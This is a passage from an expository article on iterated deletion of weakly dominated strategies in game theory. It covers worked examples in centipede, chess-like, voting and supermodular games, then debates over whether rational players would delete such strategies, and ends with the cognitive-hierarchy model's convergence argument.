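This table merges duplicate plans. For example, Ann has two complete plans in which she takes at stage 1, and they differ only in what she would do at stage 3, which she would never reach.

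Only one strategy is weakly dominated in each round:

- **Round 1.** For Bob, taking at stage 4 weakly dominates never taking. The two differ only if Ann never takes, when taking gives him 32 instead of 16.
- **Round 2.** For Ann, taking at stage 3 now weakly dominates never taking. If Bob takes at stage 4, she gets 16 instead of 8, and if he takes at stage 2, she gets 2 either way.
- **Round 3.** For Bob, taking at stage 2 now weakly dominates taking at stage 4. If Ann plans to take at stage 3, he gets 8 instead of 4.
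- **Round 4.** Ann now gets 4 from taking at stage 1 and 2 from waiting until stage 3, so we delete waiting.

Ann takes at once, and the payoffs are (4, 1), although both players would get far more if neither ever took. Each round of deletion corresponds to one step of backward induction, so a longer game with the same pattern of payoffs requires more rounds.

#### Order and ties

Games without relevant ties satisfy Marx and Swinkels's condition, so the order of deletion cannot change the final payoffs. In *Hybrid Procedures*, Koriyama and Núñez (2013) report Marx and Swinkels's conclusion that every complete order of deletion leaves the backward-induction payoffs.

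The order of deletion can still change which strategies survive. Suppose Ann can end a game at once, giving both players 3, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, giving both 1, or let Ann choose whether both get 2 or both get 0. Under backward induction, Ann ends the game at once, and Bob would let her choose if she continued, because she would choose 2.

Ending the game strictly dominates both of Ann's plans to continue. Suppose we first delete only the plan in which she continues and would later choose 2. Her remaining plan to continue would give Bob 0 if he let her choose, so stopping weakly dominates letting her choose. We then delete letting her choose, which is Bob's backward-induction strategy, and after that Ann's other plan to continue. Both players still get 3, but Bob's only remaining plan is to stop. Apt and Simon give an example with the same pattern from a textbook by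 Osborne and Rubinstein.

Relevant ties can prevent deletion from solving a game. Apt and Simon also describe a reduced form of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum. In one version, Ann demands a whole number from 0 to 100, and Bob gets the rest. He has to accept any demand below 100. If she demands all 100, he can accept or reject, and if he rejects, she gets nothing as well.

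Demanding 99 strictly dominates every lower demand, so we delete those. Bob gets 0 whether he accepts or rejects a demand for 100, so neither of his strategies dominates the other. Ann does better demanding 100 if he would accept it and 99 if he would reject it, so we cannot delete either demand. Backward induction doesn't give a single answer either, because accepting and rejecting a demand for 100 are both optimal for Bob.

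Apt and Simon show that a suitable order of weak deletion also solves finite games of perfect information with relevant ties, provided the games satisfy Marx and Swinkels's condition that ties affect all players alike. The condition is useful for games such as chess, which have many possible sequences of moves but few possible outcomes.

Koriyama and Núñez also describe a result in the other direction, by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein: under a condition on ties, solving a game by weak deletion is equivalent to backward induction in a suitably chosen game with sequential moves.

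### Chess-like games

Backward induction in chess would take an enormous number of steps, but deleting all weakly dominated strategies at once takes far fewer rounds. Ewerhart (2000) proved in *Chess-like games are dominance solvable in at most two steps* that two rounds of this deletion solve any finite, strictly competitive game of perfect information with three possible results.

In a game of this kind, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Suppose White can force a win. A strategy that always wins weakly dominates every strategy that sometimes fails to win, so one round of deletion leaves White with only winning strategies.

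Now suppose both can force a draw. If White wins some particular play of the game, Black must have made a mistake, moving from a position in which Black could have held the draw to one in which White could force a win. The two rounds rule this out:

- **Round 1.** Consider a strategy for White that can reach the position after Black's mistake but does not always win from there. A strategy that plays the same way elsewhere and forces the win from that position weakly dominates it. After this round, all of White's remaining strategies that reach the position go on to win.
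- **Round 2.** Black's mistake now leads to certain defeat whenever White reaches the position where Black can make it. Holding the draw from there does better and changes nothing elsewhere. We can therefore delete every strategy of Black's that makes the mistake in a position that White's remaining strategies can reach.

The same argument with the colours reversed removes every win for Black, so only draws remain. Each deletion relies on a better strategy that may itself have been deleted, but then another remaining strategy does at least as well. This does not show whether chess is a win or a draw with best play, and a complete plan for chess is far too large to write down.

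In *Iterated weak dominance in strictly competitive games of perfect information*, Ewerhart (2002) extended the result to games with n possible outcomes, which take at most n − 1 rounds however many moves they last. If neither player can force their favourite outcome, two rounds remove both players' favourites, and so at least two outcomes, by the same reasoning as for draws in chess. If a player can force their favourite of the outcomes that remain, one round finishes the game. Ewerhart used a variant of the centipede game to show that some games need all n − 1 rounds.

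The proof is difficult because, as Østerdal explains, the strategies left after a round of deleting all weakly dominated strategies at once may not correspond to any smaller game with sequential moves. Østerdal gives a shorter proof by first deleting only strategies that lead into clearly inferior parts of the game tree, which leaves a smaller tree. Strictly competitive games satisfy Marx and Swinkels's condition, so Østerdal can then use the theorem on order to show that deleting all weakly dominated strategies at once takes no more rounds.

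### Voting

Moulin's *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes* (1979) applied the idea to voting rules. A rule is dominance-solvable if weak deletion leads to a single winner whatever the voters' preferences, provided no voter is indifferent between two candidates.

One such rule uses a series of majority votes between two options. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara first vote between candidates A and B, and then between the winner and C. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

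| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | A | B | C |
| **Bob** | B | C | A |
| **Cara** | C | A | B |

In the last vote, voting for the less preferred candidate is weakly dominated because no other vote follows. After we delete those strategies, C would beat A with the votes of Bob and Cara, and B would beat C with the votes of Ann and Bob. So if A wins the first vote, C wins the last. Ann prefers B to C, so in the first vote, voting for B weakly dominates voting for A, even though A is her favourite. Bob also votes for B, and B wins. Each additional vote in the series adds one more round of deletion.

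Voting by veto can also be dominance-solvable. *Generalizing Gale's theorem* includes an example with two voters and three candidates, in which each voter secretly vetoes one candidate. If they veto different candidates, the remaining one wins. If they veto the same candidate, a fixed rule chooses between the other two. The table shows the winner under one possible rule:

| | Bob vetoes A | Bob vetoes B | Bob vetoes C |
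|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann vetoes A** | B | C | B |
| **Ann vetoes B** | C | C | A |
| **Ann vetoes C** | B | A | A |

Suppose Ann prefers A to B to C, and Bob has the opposite preferences. For Ann, vetoing C weakly dominates vetoing A and vetoing B. For Bob, vetoing B weakly dominates vetoing C, but neither vetoing A nor vetoing B dominates the other. Once deletion leaves Ann only her veto of C, Bob gets B by vetoing A and gets A by vetoing B, so he vetoes A. After two rounds the winner is B, the second choice of both.

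There are eight ways to choose winners for the three cases in which the voters veto the same candidate. Deletion solves the game for all preferences under only two of them, and in both, each case has a different winner.

Plurality voting games, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, are solvable only for some preferences. Amrita Dhillon and Ben Lockwood's *When are plurality rule voting games dominance-solvable?* (2004) gives conditions for solvability based on how many voters agree about which candidate is worst.

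With three candidates, X, Y and Z, deletion solves the voting game if more than two-thirds of voters consider the same candidate worst. Suppose that seven out of ten voters consider Z worst, and that ties are broken at random. In the first round, we delete voting for one's worst candidate, so Z can get at most three votes. The seven voters who oppose Z must vote for X or Y, so one of these gets at least four votes and Z cannot win or tie. In the second round, each voter's vote for the one they prefer of X and Y weakly dominates their other remaining vote, which leaves each voter with one vote.

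If only six of nine voters consider Z worst, each candidate could still get three votes after the first round of deletion, and Z might win the tie, so the argument doesn't work. Dhillon and Lockwood also found that if the game is solvable and the electorate is made large enough by adding copies of every voter, the winner is always a candidate whom no other would beat in a two-way majority vote.

### Games with ordered strategies

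Many games are supermodular, meaning that strategies can be ordered from low to high, like prices or levels of effort, and a player gains more from choosing a higher strategy when others choose higher ones. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that strict deletion in these games leaves only strategies between those of the lowest and the highest Nash equilibrium. Strict deletion therefore solves any finite supermodular game with only one equilibrium.

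Joel Sobel extended Milgrom and Roberts's analysis of supermodular games to cover weak deletion in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* (2019). He bounded the strategies that can survive by starting from the lowest and highest strategies and repeatedly taking best replies. If the two bounds meet, each player has only one strategy left and the game is solved.

To see how the lower limit rises, let b be a player's highest best reply when everyone else plays their lowest strategy. Against those strategies, b does at least as well as any lower strategy s. The advantage of b over s can only grow if the others play higher strategies, so b does at least as well as s against everything. It therefore weakly dominates s unless the two always give the same payoff. We can then raise the player's lower limit to b, do the same for the other players, and repeat in the smaller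 game. The upper limit falls in the same way, using the lowest best reply to everyone else's highest strategies.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob each choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3, and each player's payoff is the lower of the two efforts. All three profiles in which they choose the same effort are equilibria, and strict deletion removes nothing. But if Bob chooses 1, every effort gives Ann a payoff of 1, so her highest best reply is 3. The lower limit rises to 3 for both players, and one round of weak deletion solves the game.

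This depends on effort carrying no payoff penalty. If each unit of effort subtracts half a unit from the player's payoff, all three equilibria become strict, so no order of weak deletion can remove any of them. The lower limit stays at 1 and the upper limit at 3.

### Mechanisms built to be solved by deletion

We can also design a game so that deletion solves it. Suppose three partners know each other's preferences, and an outside planner wants to choose a project that depends on those preferences. If the planner asks them, they might all give the same false answer, and none of them could change the result alone. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima avoided this problem by splitting the decision into many small parts.

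A simplified version of their mechanism has three elements:

- **A test report.** Each partner reports their own preferences. With a small probability, the planner gives that partner something from a menu on the basis of this report alone, so a false report costs them something.
- **Many lists.** Each partner also submits K lists of all three partners' preferences. The planner picks a number k from 1 to K at random and uses everyone's k-th list. If at least two of these lists agree, the planner chooses the project intended for those preferences, and otherwise chooses a default project.
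- **A small fine.** The planner checks the lists in order against the test reports. Whoever is first to submit a list that conflicts with the reports pays a fine, and if several partners do so at the same point, they all pay.

The fine is smaller than the expected loss from a false test report, so nobody lies in the test to avoid the fine. We can therefore delete false test reports in the first round.

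If Bob's and Cara's first lists are both true, a lie in Ann's first list does not affect the choice of project, because the other two lists agree. The lie also exposes her to the fine at once, so telling the truth is at least as good. If Bob or Cara lies in their first list, Ann avoids the fine by telling the truth and pays it by lying. Her list might also affect the project, but the planner uses the first lists with probability only 1/K. If the best and worst projects differ by 100 in value to her, the fine is 1 and K = 101, her expected gain from changing the project is at most 100/101. This is less than the fine, so telling the truth is strictly better.

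Reporting a true first list therefore weakly dominates reporting a false one, whatever the later lists contain. Once we delete false first lists, the same argument applies to the second lists, and so on. In this example, deletion takes 102 rounds, one for the test reports and one for each of the 101 lists. At the end, everyone tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. A smaller fine also works but requires more lists and therefore more rounds.

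In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (1992), Abreu and Matsushima designed their mechanism to need only strict deletion. It produces the planner's intended choice with probability close to 1, since there is always a small chance that the test decides the result. Their *Exact Implementation* (1994) uses weak deletion to produce the intended choice with certainty. The test therefore must not affect the result when everyone is truthful, so a true test report can be only weakly better than a false one. With three or more players who know one another's preferences, and with small fines available, such mechanisms can implement almost any rule for choosing an outcome, provided the players complete the deletion.

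## Whether rational players should delete weakly dominated strategies

A prediction based on deleting weakly dominated strategies is convincing only if the players have some reason to follow the same steps as the analyst. Game theorists disagree about whether rational players would do so, because the first round of deletion assumes that players are cautious and treat every opposing strategy as possible, while the second seems to assume that they rule out the strategies just deleted.

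### The argument for deleting in rounds

The usual argument has four steps:

1. **Caution.** A cautious player does not rule out anything the others might do, so the player's belief has full support. A weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply to such a belief, so a cautious player never chooses one.
2. **Knowledge of caution.** Each player knows that the others are cautious and will therefore avoid their weakly dominated strategies.
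3. **A smaller game.** Each player can ignore those strategies and apply the same caution to the ones that remain. Further strategies may now be weakly dominated, and the player avoids these too.
4. **Repetition.** Everyone knows that everyone reasons this way, so the players can repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to delete.

The last step requires caution to be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows the players are cautious, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

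With strict dominance, by contrast, players' later conclusions cannot undermine an earlier deletion, because a strictly dominated strategy stays dominated however many of the opponents' strategies the player rules out.

### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson (1991) showed in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge* that the argument can lead to a contradiction when applied to weak dominance. The next game, from *Dominance rationality* (Hillas and Samet, 2020), has the same structure as one of Samuelson's examples.

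| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Ann: B** | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |

For Ann, T weakly dominates B because both give her the same payoff against L and T gives her more against R. If she is cautious, she plays T. Bob knows this and plays L, which gives him 1 instead of 0, so deletion leaves (T, L).

But if Ann can follow Bob's reasoning, she knows that he will play L. Both of her strategies then give her 2, so she has no reason to avoid B. The reasoning is circular, because if she might play B, Bob might play R, which gives her a reason to avoid B.

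According to a textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, quoted in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2013), players avoid weakly dominated strategies because they assign a positive probability to every combination of the others' strategies. This assumption "clashes with the logic of iterated deletion", in which players do not expect the others to use deleted strategies.

Samuelson made the contradiction precise by asking which strategies each player might choose. Suppose caution is common knowledge and the players know each other's sets of possible choices. Each set must then contain exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated given the other player's set. No pair of sets passes this test in the game above:

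- If Bob's set contains only L, Ann's strategies tie and her set contains both. But then neither of Bob's strategies dominates the other, so his set should also contain R.
- If Bob's set contains R, with or without L, Ann's set contains only T. But then Bob's set should contain only L.

Samuelson showed that in this kind of game the contradiction remains even if the players do not know each other's sets.

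In other games, more than one pair of sets passes the test. Two pairs pass in the earlier two-by-two game where both players get 1 in every cell except (B, R). In one, Ann might choose T or B and Bob chooses L. In the other, Ann chooses T and Bob might choose L or R. The result of weak deletion, in which Ann chooses only T and Bob only L, fails the test.

The test is demanding because it requires a player's set to include *every* undominated strategy. If players could leave some out, T alone and L alone would pass in both games. Samuelson considered this option and objected that something other than dominance would then have to explain why Ann avoids B when she knows Bob will play L.

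### Caution relative to what a player knows

Hillas and Samet keep the assumption of common knowledge but require less caution. Their players avoid only strategies that are weakly dominated given what they know. Ann can play B if she knows that Bob will play L, but not if she thinks he might play R. Their condition therefore rules out the profile (B, R) but not (B, L).

They call (B, R) a flaw. A profile is a flaw if one of the players has an alternative that meets two conditions:

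- It weakly dominates the player's strategy against those choices of the others that can still occur alongside that strategy.
- It gives the player a strictly higher payoff in this particular profile.

Once we delete (B, R), Bob knows that Ann plays T whenever he plays R. He would do better with L, so (T, R) is also a flaw. This leaves (T, L) and (B, L).

Hillas and Samet extend an idea that Stalnaker introduced in 1994. They prove that a profile is compatible with common knowledge of this kind of rationality exactly when it survives the repeated deletion of flaws. A flaw remains a flaw after we delete other profiles, so the order of deletion does not matter.

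In the three-by-two game where the order of weak deletion determined whether Ann got 1 or 2, the flaws are (T, R) and (B, L). Deleting them leaves four profiles, all equilibria, with payoffs of (1, 1) or (2, 1).

This account is consistent, but it doesn't justify even one round of weak deletion, since Ann may still play B in the first game. A pure equilibrium is never a flaw, so even the equilibrium in which all three committee members vote for the proposal they dislike survives. The result also depends on knowledge, which cannot be mistaken. According to Hillas and Samet, Bonanno and Tsakas showed in 2018 that deleting flaws does not describe what follows from common belief.

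### One weak round, then strict rounds

We could instead keep full caution and give up certainty. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, suppose that players are almost certain of each other's payoffs. In the first game, Ann then gives R a small probability, which makes T her only best reply. Bob thinks Ann will very probably play T, which makes L his only best reply. The reasoning is no longer circular, and the players choose (T, L).

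However, slight doubt does not justify every later round of deleting weakly dominated strategies. In the next game, Ann can stay out, or enter and choose X or Y.

| | Bob: X | Bob: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: X** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Full weak deletion takes three rounds. Staying out strictly dominates X for Ann, so we delete her X. Y now weakly dominates X for Bob, because both give him the same payoff if Ann stays out and Y gives him more if she plays Y. Once we delete Bob's X, Ann gets 3 from Y and only 2 from staying out, which leaves (Y, Y).

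Now suppose Bob is 99% sure that Ann's payoffs are as shown, and expects her to stay out if they are. If they are different, he thinks she will probably enter and play X. Bob's two strategies tie exactly when Ann stays out, so only the case where her payoffs are different affects his choice, and he plays X. He would do so even if the chance of different payoffs were one in a million. If Ann expects Bob to play X, staying out is her best reply, and both get 2.

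A small enough doubt about payoffs cannot overturn strict dominance in the same way. If one strategy is better than another against everything an opponent with the expected payoffs might do, it is still better when there is a small enough chance that the opponent has different payoffs.

Dekel and Fudenberg concluded that rationality with slight doubt justifies only one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, as this is now called, solves the first game but deletes only Ann's X in the entry game.

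More precisely, they proved that a profile survives the procedure exactly when it is the limit of profiles that survive full weak deletion in a sequence of games in which the doubt about payoffs shrinks to zero. To construct such games, they suppose that everyone has the expected payoffs with probability 1 − 1/n. With probability 1/n, only one player has them, and the others are indifferent between all their strategies. The strategies that this doubt supports still survive as n grows.

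The procedure therefore keeps every strategy that a player could justify by some slight doubt, though a particular doubt may justify fewer. For example, if Bob thought that an Ann with unusual payoffs would play Y, he would play Y himself.

Börgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, also arrived at the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, but from a more general starting point. He assumed that players maximise expected payoff and have full-support beliefs, and that these facts are approximately common knowledge. Roughly, everyone thinks them very likely, thinks it very likely that the others do too, and so on. Players' choices are consistent with these assumptions if and only if their strategies survive the procedure. The procedure depends on how we model uncertainty. De Bruin (2008), in *Common knowledge of payoff uncertainty in games*, modelled uncertainty about payoffs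 without probabilities and obtained a different procedure.

Dekel and Fudenberg's main example is a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies leaves only defection in every round, whereas the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure allows some cooperation.

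With three rounds, Bob might respond to Ann's cooperation in the first round by cooperating in the second, because he suspects that she has unusual payoffs and will reward him in the third. If Ann's payoffs are in fact ordinary, she might cooperate at first to take advantage of this. Their expectations then do not match, because Bob's response makes sense only if he thinks ordinary players rarely do what Ann is doing. Nash equilibrium does not allow this mismatch, and if the doubt about payoffs is small enough, ordinary players always defect in equilibrium. The procedure's predictions are weaker partly because it lets players misjudge each other.

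### Lexicographic beliefs

Lexicographic beliefs, which Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel introduced in 1991, offer a way to keep full weak deletion. A player has a ranked list of beliefs instead of a single one, chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the first belief, and uses each later belief only to break ties left by the earlier ones.

In the first game, suppose Ann's first belief is that Bob will play L and her second is that he will play R. T and B both give her 2 under the first belief, but T gives 3 and B gives 2 under the second, so she plays T. Bob's first belief is that Ann will play T and his second is that she will play B, and he plays L. Ann can therefore expect L and still have a reason to avoid B.

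A lexicographic belief is an ordered list of beliefs, and it has full support if every strategy of the other players has positive probability somewhere in the list. Schulte (2003) notes in *Respect for Public Preferences and Iterated Backward Inference* that players with such beliefs never choose a weakly dominated strategy. The strategy that dominates it is at least as good under every belief in the list, and strictly better under the first one that gives positive probability to a case where it has an advantage.

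*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) defines a sense in which Ann can think Bob is rational even if her list includes the possibility that he is irrational. A player *assumes* an event if they consider it infinitely more likely than its opposite. When there are finitely many possibilities and the player's belief has full support, this means that the list begins with beliefs that give the event probability 1, and all the later beliefs give it probability 0. Every possibility consistent with the event therefore comes before any that is not.

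Assuming that the others are rational requires more than a first belief that they are. In the entry game, suppose Bob's first belief is that Ann stays out, his second is that she plays X, and his third is that she plays Y. His first belief is consistent with her being rational. But Ann could rationally play Y if she expected Bob to play Y, whereas she could never rationally play X. Because Bob ranks X above Y, he does not assume that she is rational. If he did, he would rank Y above X and play Y himself. Brandenburger and colleagues note that requiring only the first belief to give rationality probability 1 leads back to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure.

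Assumption also differs from ordinary belief in that a player can assume a specific claim without assuming a more general one that follows from it. Suppose Bob has a third strategy, C, and Ann's first belief is that he plays L, while her second gives R and C equal probability. She assumes that Bob plays L, but not that he plays either L or R, because R is no more likely than C. Someone who is certain of L in the ordinary sense would also be certain of L or R. The same problem can arise with claims about Bob's reasoning, so the definition of each level of reasoning has to include all the earlier levels.

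### What each round requires

Brandenburger and colleagues call a player rational if the player has a lexicographic belief with full support and plays a best reply to it. At the first level of assumption, players are rational and assume that the others are rational. At the second, they also assume that the others meet the first level's conditions, and so on. The main result is that m levels of assumption yield exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of weak deletion. The three rounds in the entry game therefore require two levels.

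The result needs a rich enough set of types. A type describes what a player believes about the others' strategies and types, and therefore about their beliefs. The set of types is complete if it includes every possible full-support lexicographic belief and at least one belief without full support. The second condition is there because players who consider everything possible should also consider it possible that another player rules something out.

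To see why completeness matters, suppose the entry game has only one type of Ann, and she expects Bob to play X. Neither X nor Y is rational for her, so Bob can assume she is rational and still rank X above Y. He plays X, she stays out, and both can assume each other's rationality at every level. Brandenburger and colleagues interpret a restricted set of types as the context of the game, such as the players' earlier experiences. A shared history may therefore support an outcome that weak deletion removes.

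With a complete set of types, each round of deletion requires players to consider every surviving strategy infinitely more likely than every strategy deleted so far. Considering all the deleted strategies very unlikely is not enough, because a player's choice can depend on which of them the player considers more likely.

The four-stage centipede game shows how demanding this is. Deletion predicts that Ann takes the larger pile at stage 1, so Bob gets 1 whatever he plans. His plan depends on how he ranks two possibilities he does not expect, that Ann takes at stage 3 and that she never takes. If he ranks taking at stage 3 higher, he plans to take at stage 2, which would give him 8 instead of 4. If he ranks never taking higher, he plans to wait until stage 4, which would give him 32 instead of 8.

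Round 2 of deletion removes Ann's plan never to take, but her plan to take at stage 3 survives until round 4, so deletion requires the first ranking. If Ann passes at stage 1, Bob must still think that she is rational and expects him to be rational, even though she has done something he considered infinitely unlikely. Under Dekel and Fudenberg's account, he may conclude instead that her payoffs are not what he thought. The case for full weak deletion therefore depends largely on what players infer from surprising moves. The relative size of very small probabilities can also matter in the cognitive-hierarchy model when τ is large.

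The ranking places surviving strategies above deleted ones, but it does not order strategies deleted in the same round. In the three-by-two game, M is Ann's only undominated strategy. If Bob assumes that she is rational, he ranks M first, but he may rank T above B and play L, or B above T and play R. Assumption therefore supports deleting T and B together, which leaves the game unsolved. It gives no reason to delete only one of them first. If a game can be solved only by a particular order of deletion, this argument does not show that rational players would reach the solution.

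### Can the reasoning go on forever?

Any finite game needs only finitely many rounds of deletion, so a finite number of levels is always enough, though the number depends on the game. A single condition for all games would be that players assume each other's rationality at every level, which Brandenburger and colleagues call common assumption of rationality. They proved that this is impossible if the set of types is complete and continuous, unless the players are indifferent between all their strategies. Continuous means that similar types have similar beliefs.

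The reason is that Ann's list of beliefs is finite. At each level, some types of Bob reason that far but no further. To assume the next level, Ann must rank these types below the ones that continue, which uses up another place in her list. Even when no strategies are left to delete, there are always more types to separate, so she eventually reaches her first belief and has no higher place to use. Brandenburger and colleagues suspect that infinite lists would not help, as long as each list has a first belief.

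Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption*, questioned the framework's rule that the beliefs in a player's list must essentially not overlap. According to Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, dropping that rule does not remove the impossibility.

Keisler and Lee avoided this problem by dropping continuity. For every finite game, they constructed a complete set of types in which common assumption of rationality is possible. In any such set, the levels stop excluding types after finitely many steps, so a finite list is long enough. The players then choose exactly the strategies that survive deletion of all weakly dominated strategies in each round.

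The connection between continuity and the players' reasoning is less clear. Keisler and Lee show that each of their sets of types has a continuous counterpart with the same beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, and so on, in which common assumption is impossible. They attribute the difference to how cautious a player must be to assume an event.

Their construction also depends on the game, so it does not provide the uniform foundation Brandenburger and colleagues had hoped for. Whether one complete set of types could work for all games with the same strategies is an open question. Keisler and Lee report that Catonini and De Vito, and separately Yang, constructed continuous sets of types that satisfy a condition weaker than common assumption in every game.

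## The cognitive-hierarchy model and its convergence claim

Justifying full weak deletion requires players to reason about each other's reasoning for almost as many levels as there are rounds. The less demanding cognitive-hierarchy model assumes that players think a limited number of steps ahead and believe everyone else thinks fewer. Their beliefs are therefore partly wrong, and play is generally not an equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues nevertheless argued that as the average number of steps grows, play approaches any equilibrium that weak deletion reaches in finitely many rounds.

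### How players choose

Each player has a level, which is the number of thinking steps they take. The share of the population at level k is f(k), and the share at level k or below is F(k).

Level-0 players do not reason strategically. If they have m strategies, they choose each with probability 1/m. Camerer and colleagues call this uniform choice a placeholder that later research could change. Most of the theory requires only that level-0 players choose every strategy with positive probability.

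A player at level 1 or above believes that all the others are at lower levels, in their true proportions. A level-k player therefore thinks that the share of others at level h is

g_k(h) = f(h) / F(k − 1) for h below k, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if 20% of the population is at level 0 and 30% at level 1, a level-2 player ignores the remaining 50% and thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Camerer and colleagues justify this by noting that people have limited working memory, do not always recognise their own limits, and tend to overrate their skill relative to others.

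The player then chooses a best reply to this belief. In a two-player game, the expected payoff from strategy s is

E_k(s) = Σₜ u(s, t) Σ_{h<k} g_k(h) P_h(t),

where P_h(t) is the probability that a level-h opponent plays t. Players above level 0 make no mistakes in finding the best reply. If several strategies tie for best, they choose each of these with equal probability.

We can solve the model one level at a time. Level 0 determines what level 1 does, the two together determine what level 2 does, and so on. Finding a Nash equilibrium is different, because the players' strategies must all be best replies to one another. The same circularity would arise if players recognised others at their own level. Camerer and colleagues tried that version on five data sets and found it fitted worse.

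Beliefs become more accurate at higher levels. The sum of the absolute differences between g_k(h) and f(h) over all levels h is 2[1 − F(k − 1)], which shrinks towards zero as k rises. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls such beliefs "truncated rational expectations" because they are correct about everyone below the player's own level.

### Why the levels follow a Poisson distribution

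The model still needs a value of f(k) for every level. Camerer and colleagues reason that each extra step is harder, because a level-k player has to work out what all the lower levels do and then combine the results. If working memory limits this, the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) should fall as k rises. They assume that it is proportional to 1/k. Calling the constant τ, we get

f(k) = (τ/k) f(k − 1), and therefore f(k) = f(0) τᵏ/k!.

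The shares must add up to 1, so f(0) = e^(−τ) and

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ/k!.

This is the Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are both τ. With τ = 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting play in new games, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3, and 7% are at higher levels.

The working-memory argument supports a falling ratio, but not specifically one proportional to 1/k. The case for that exact form is mostly practical. It has only one parameter, and Camerer and colleagues found that letting the shares up to level 7 vary freely improved the log likelihood by less than 1% in four of five data sets. *Cognitive Hierarchy* also reports only a marginal improvement from an unrestricted distribution. However, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, suggest that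 the Poisson form is too restrictive in some applications. For instance, it always implies some level-0 players, while estimates of the level-k model often find none.

### How it differs from the level-k model

In the level-k model, a player at level k believes everyone else is exactly at level k − 1. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used this idea to study guessing games with numbers from 0 to 100 and a multiplier of p. Level 0 names 50, level 1 names 50p, and level k names 50pᵏ.

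With p = 2/3, players at levels 1 to 3 name about 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 in the level-k model. In the cognitive-hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, they name about 33.3, 26.7 and 23.9, if the group is large enough to ignore each player's own effect on the average. The level-2 player names a higher number in the cognitive-hierarchy model because she thinks 40% of the others are at level 0. With τ = 100, the last two numbers fall to 22.3 and 15.0, so the two models give nearly the same numbers for these low levels when τ is large.

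Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson's 1994 model falls between the two. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, explain that its players are at levels 0 to 2 and respond noisily, choosing better strategies more often than worse ones, but not always. A level-2 player responds to a noisy version of level 1. Stahl and Wilson interpret the extra noise as the player allowing for some level-0 opponents rather than assuming that everyone else is at level 1.

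Camerer and colleagues object that beliefs in the level-k model become less accurate at high levels, because a level-10 player thinks that everyone else is at level 9 when hardly anyone is. But the level-k model is more closely connected to strict deletion. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) shows that a level-k player's choice always survives k rounds of strict deletion. Crawford and colleagues note that this can fail in the cognitive-hierarchy model, where a level-2 player gives some weight to level-0 players, who may use strictly dominated strategies. The level-2 player may therefore choose a strategy that only makes sense against those dominated strategies.

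Chong, Ho and Camerer combine the two approaches in *A generalized cognitive hierarchy model of games* by raising the share of each lower level to a power α before forming the player's belief. Setting α = 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy model, and letting α grow without limit gives a variant of the level-k model in which players think everyone else is at the most common lower level.

### The argument for convergence

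Camerer and colleagues' argument has five steps:

1. **If τ is very large, a level-k player thinks that nearly everyone is at level k − 1.** The Poisson formula gives f(k − 1)/f(k − 2) = τ/(k − 1), which grows without limit as τ does.
2. **Level-1 players never choose a weakly dominated strategy.** They reply to level-0 players, who use every strategy with positive probability, and a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply to a full-support belief.
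3. **Each higher level carries out another round of deletion.** Level-2 players act as if nearly everyone were at level 1 and had stopped using weakly dominated strategies. They therefore avoid strategies that are weakly dominated in the game that remains. Level-3 players avoid those that are weakly dominated after that, and so on.
4. **Once some level plays a pure equilibrium, every higher level plays it too.**
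5. **Play therefore converges to the equilibrium as τ grows without limit.** Deletion needs only finitely many rounds, so some fixed level reaches the equilibrium, and the share of players below that level tends to zero.

The first step holds the level fixed while τ increases. The table shows the share of other players that a player believes to be exactly one level below their own.

| Player's level | τ = 1.5 | τ = 20 | τ = 100 |
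|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| **3** | 31% | 90% | 98% |
| **4** | 13% | 86% | 97% |

This share is much smaller for levels close to τ. With τ = 20, a level-21 player thinks that only about 16% of the others are at level 20. The first three steps directly describe only the low levels, but most of the population is at levels near τ. The fourth step extends the result to all higher levels.

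The first step also depends on the Poisson distribution. If each level were instead 99% as common as the one below, the average level would be 99, but no player would think the level just below their own was more common than the others.

The second step also holds for higher levels, because they all give some weight to level 0. Level-0 players need not choose uniformly, as long as they play every strategy with positive probability. The third step is less certain, because level-1 players may use only some of the strategies that survive the first round.

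#### Why higher levels stay at the equilibrium

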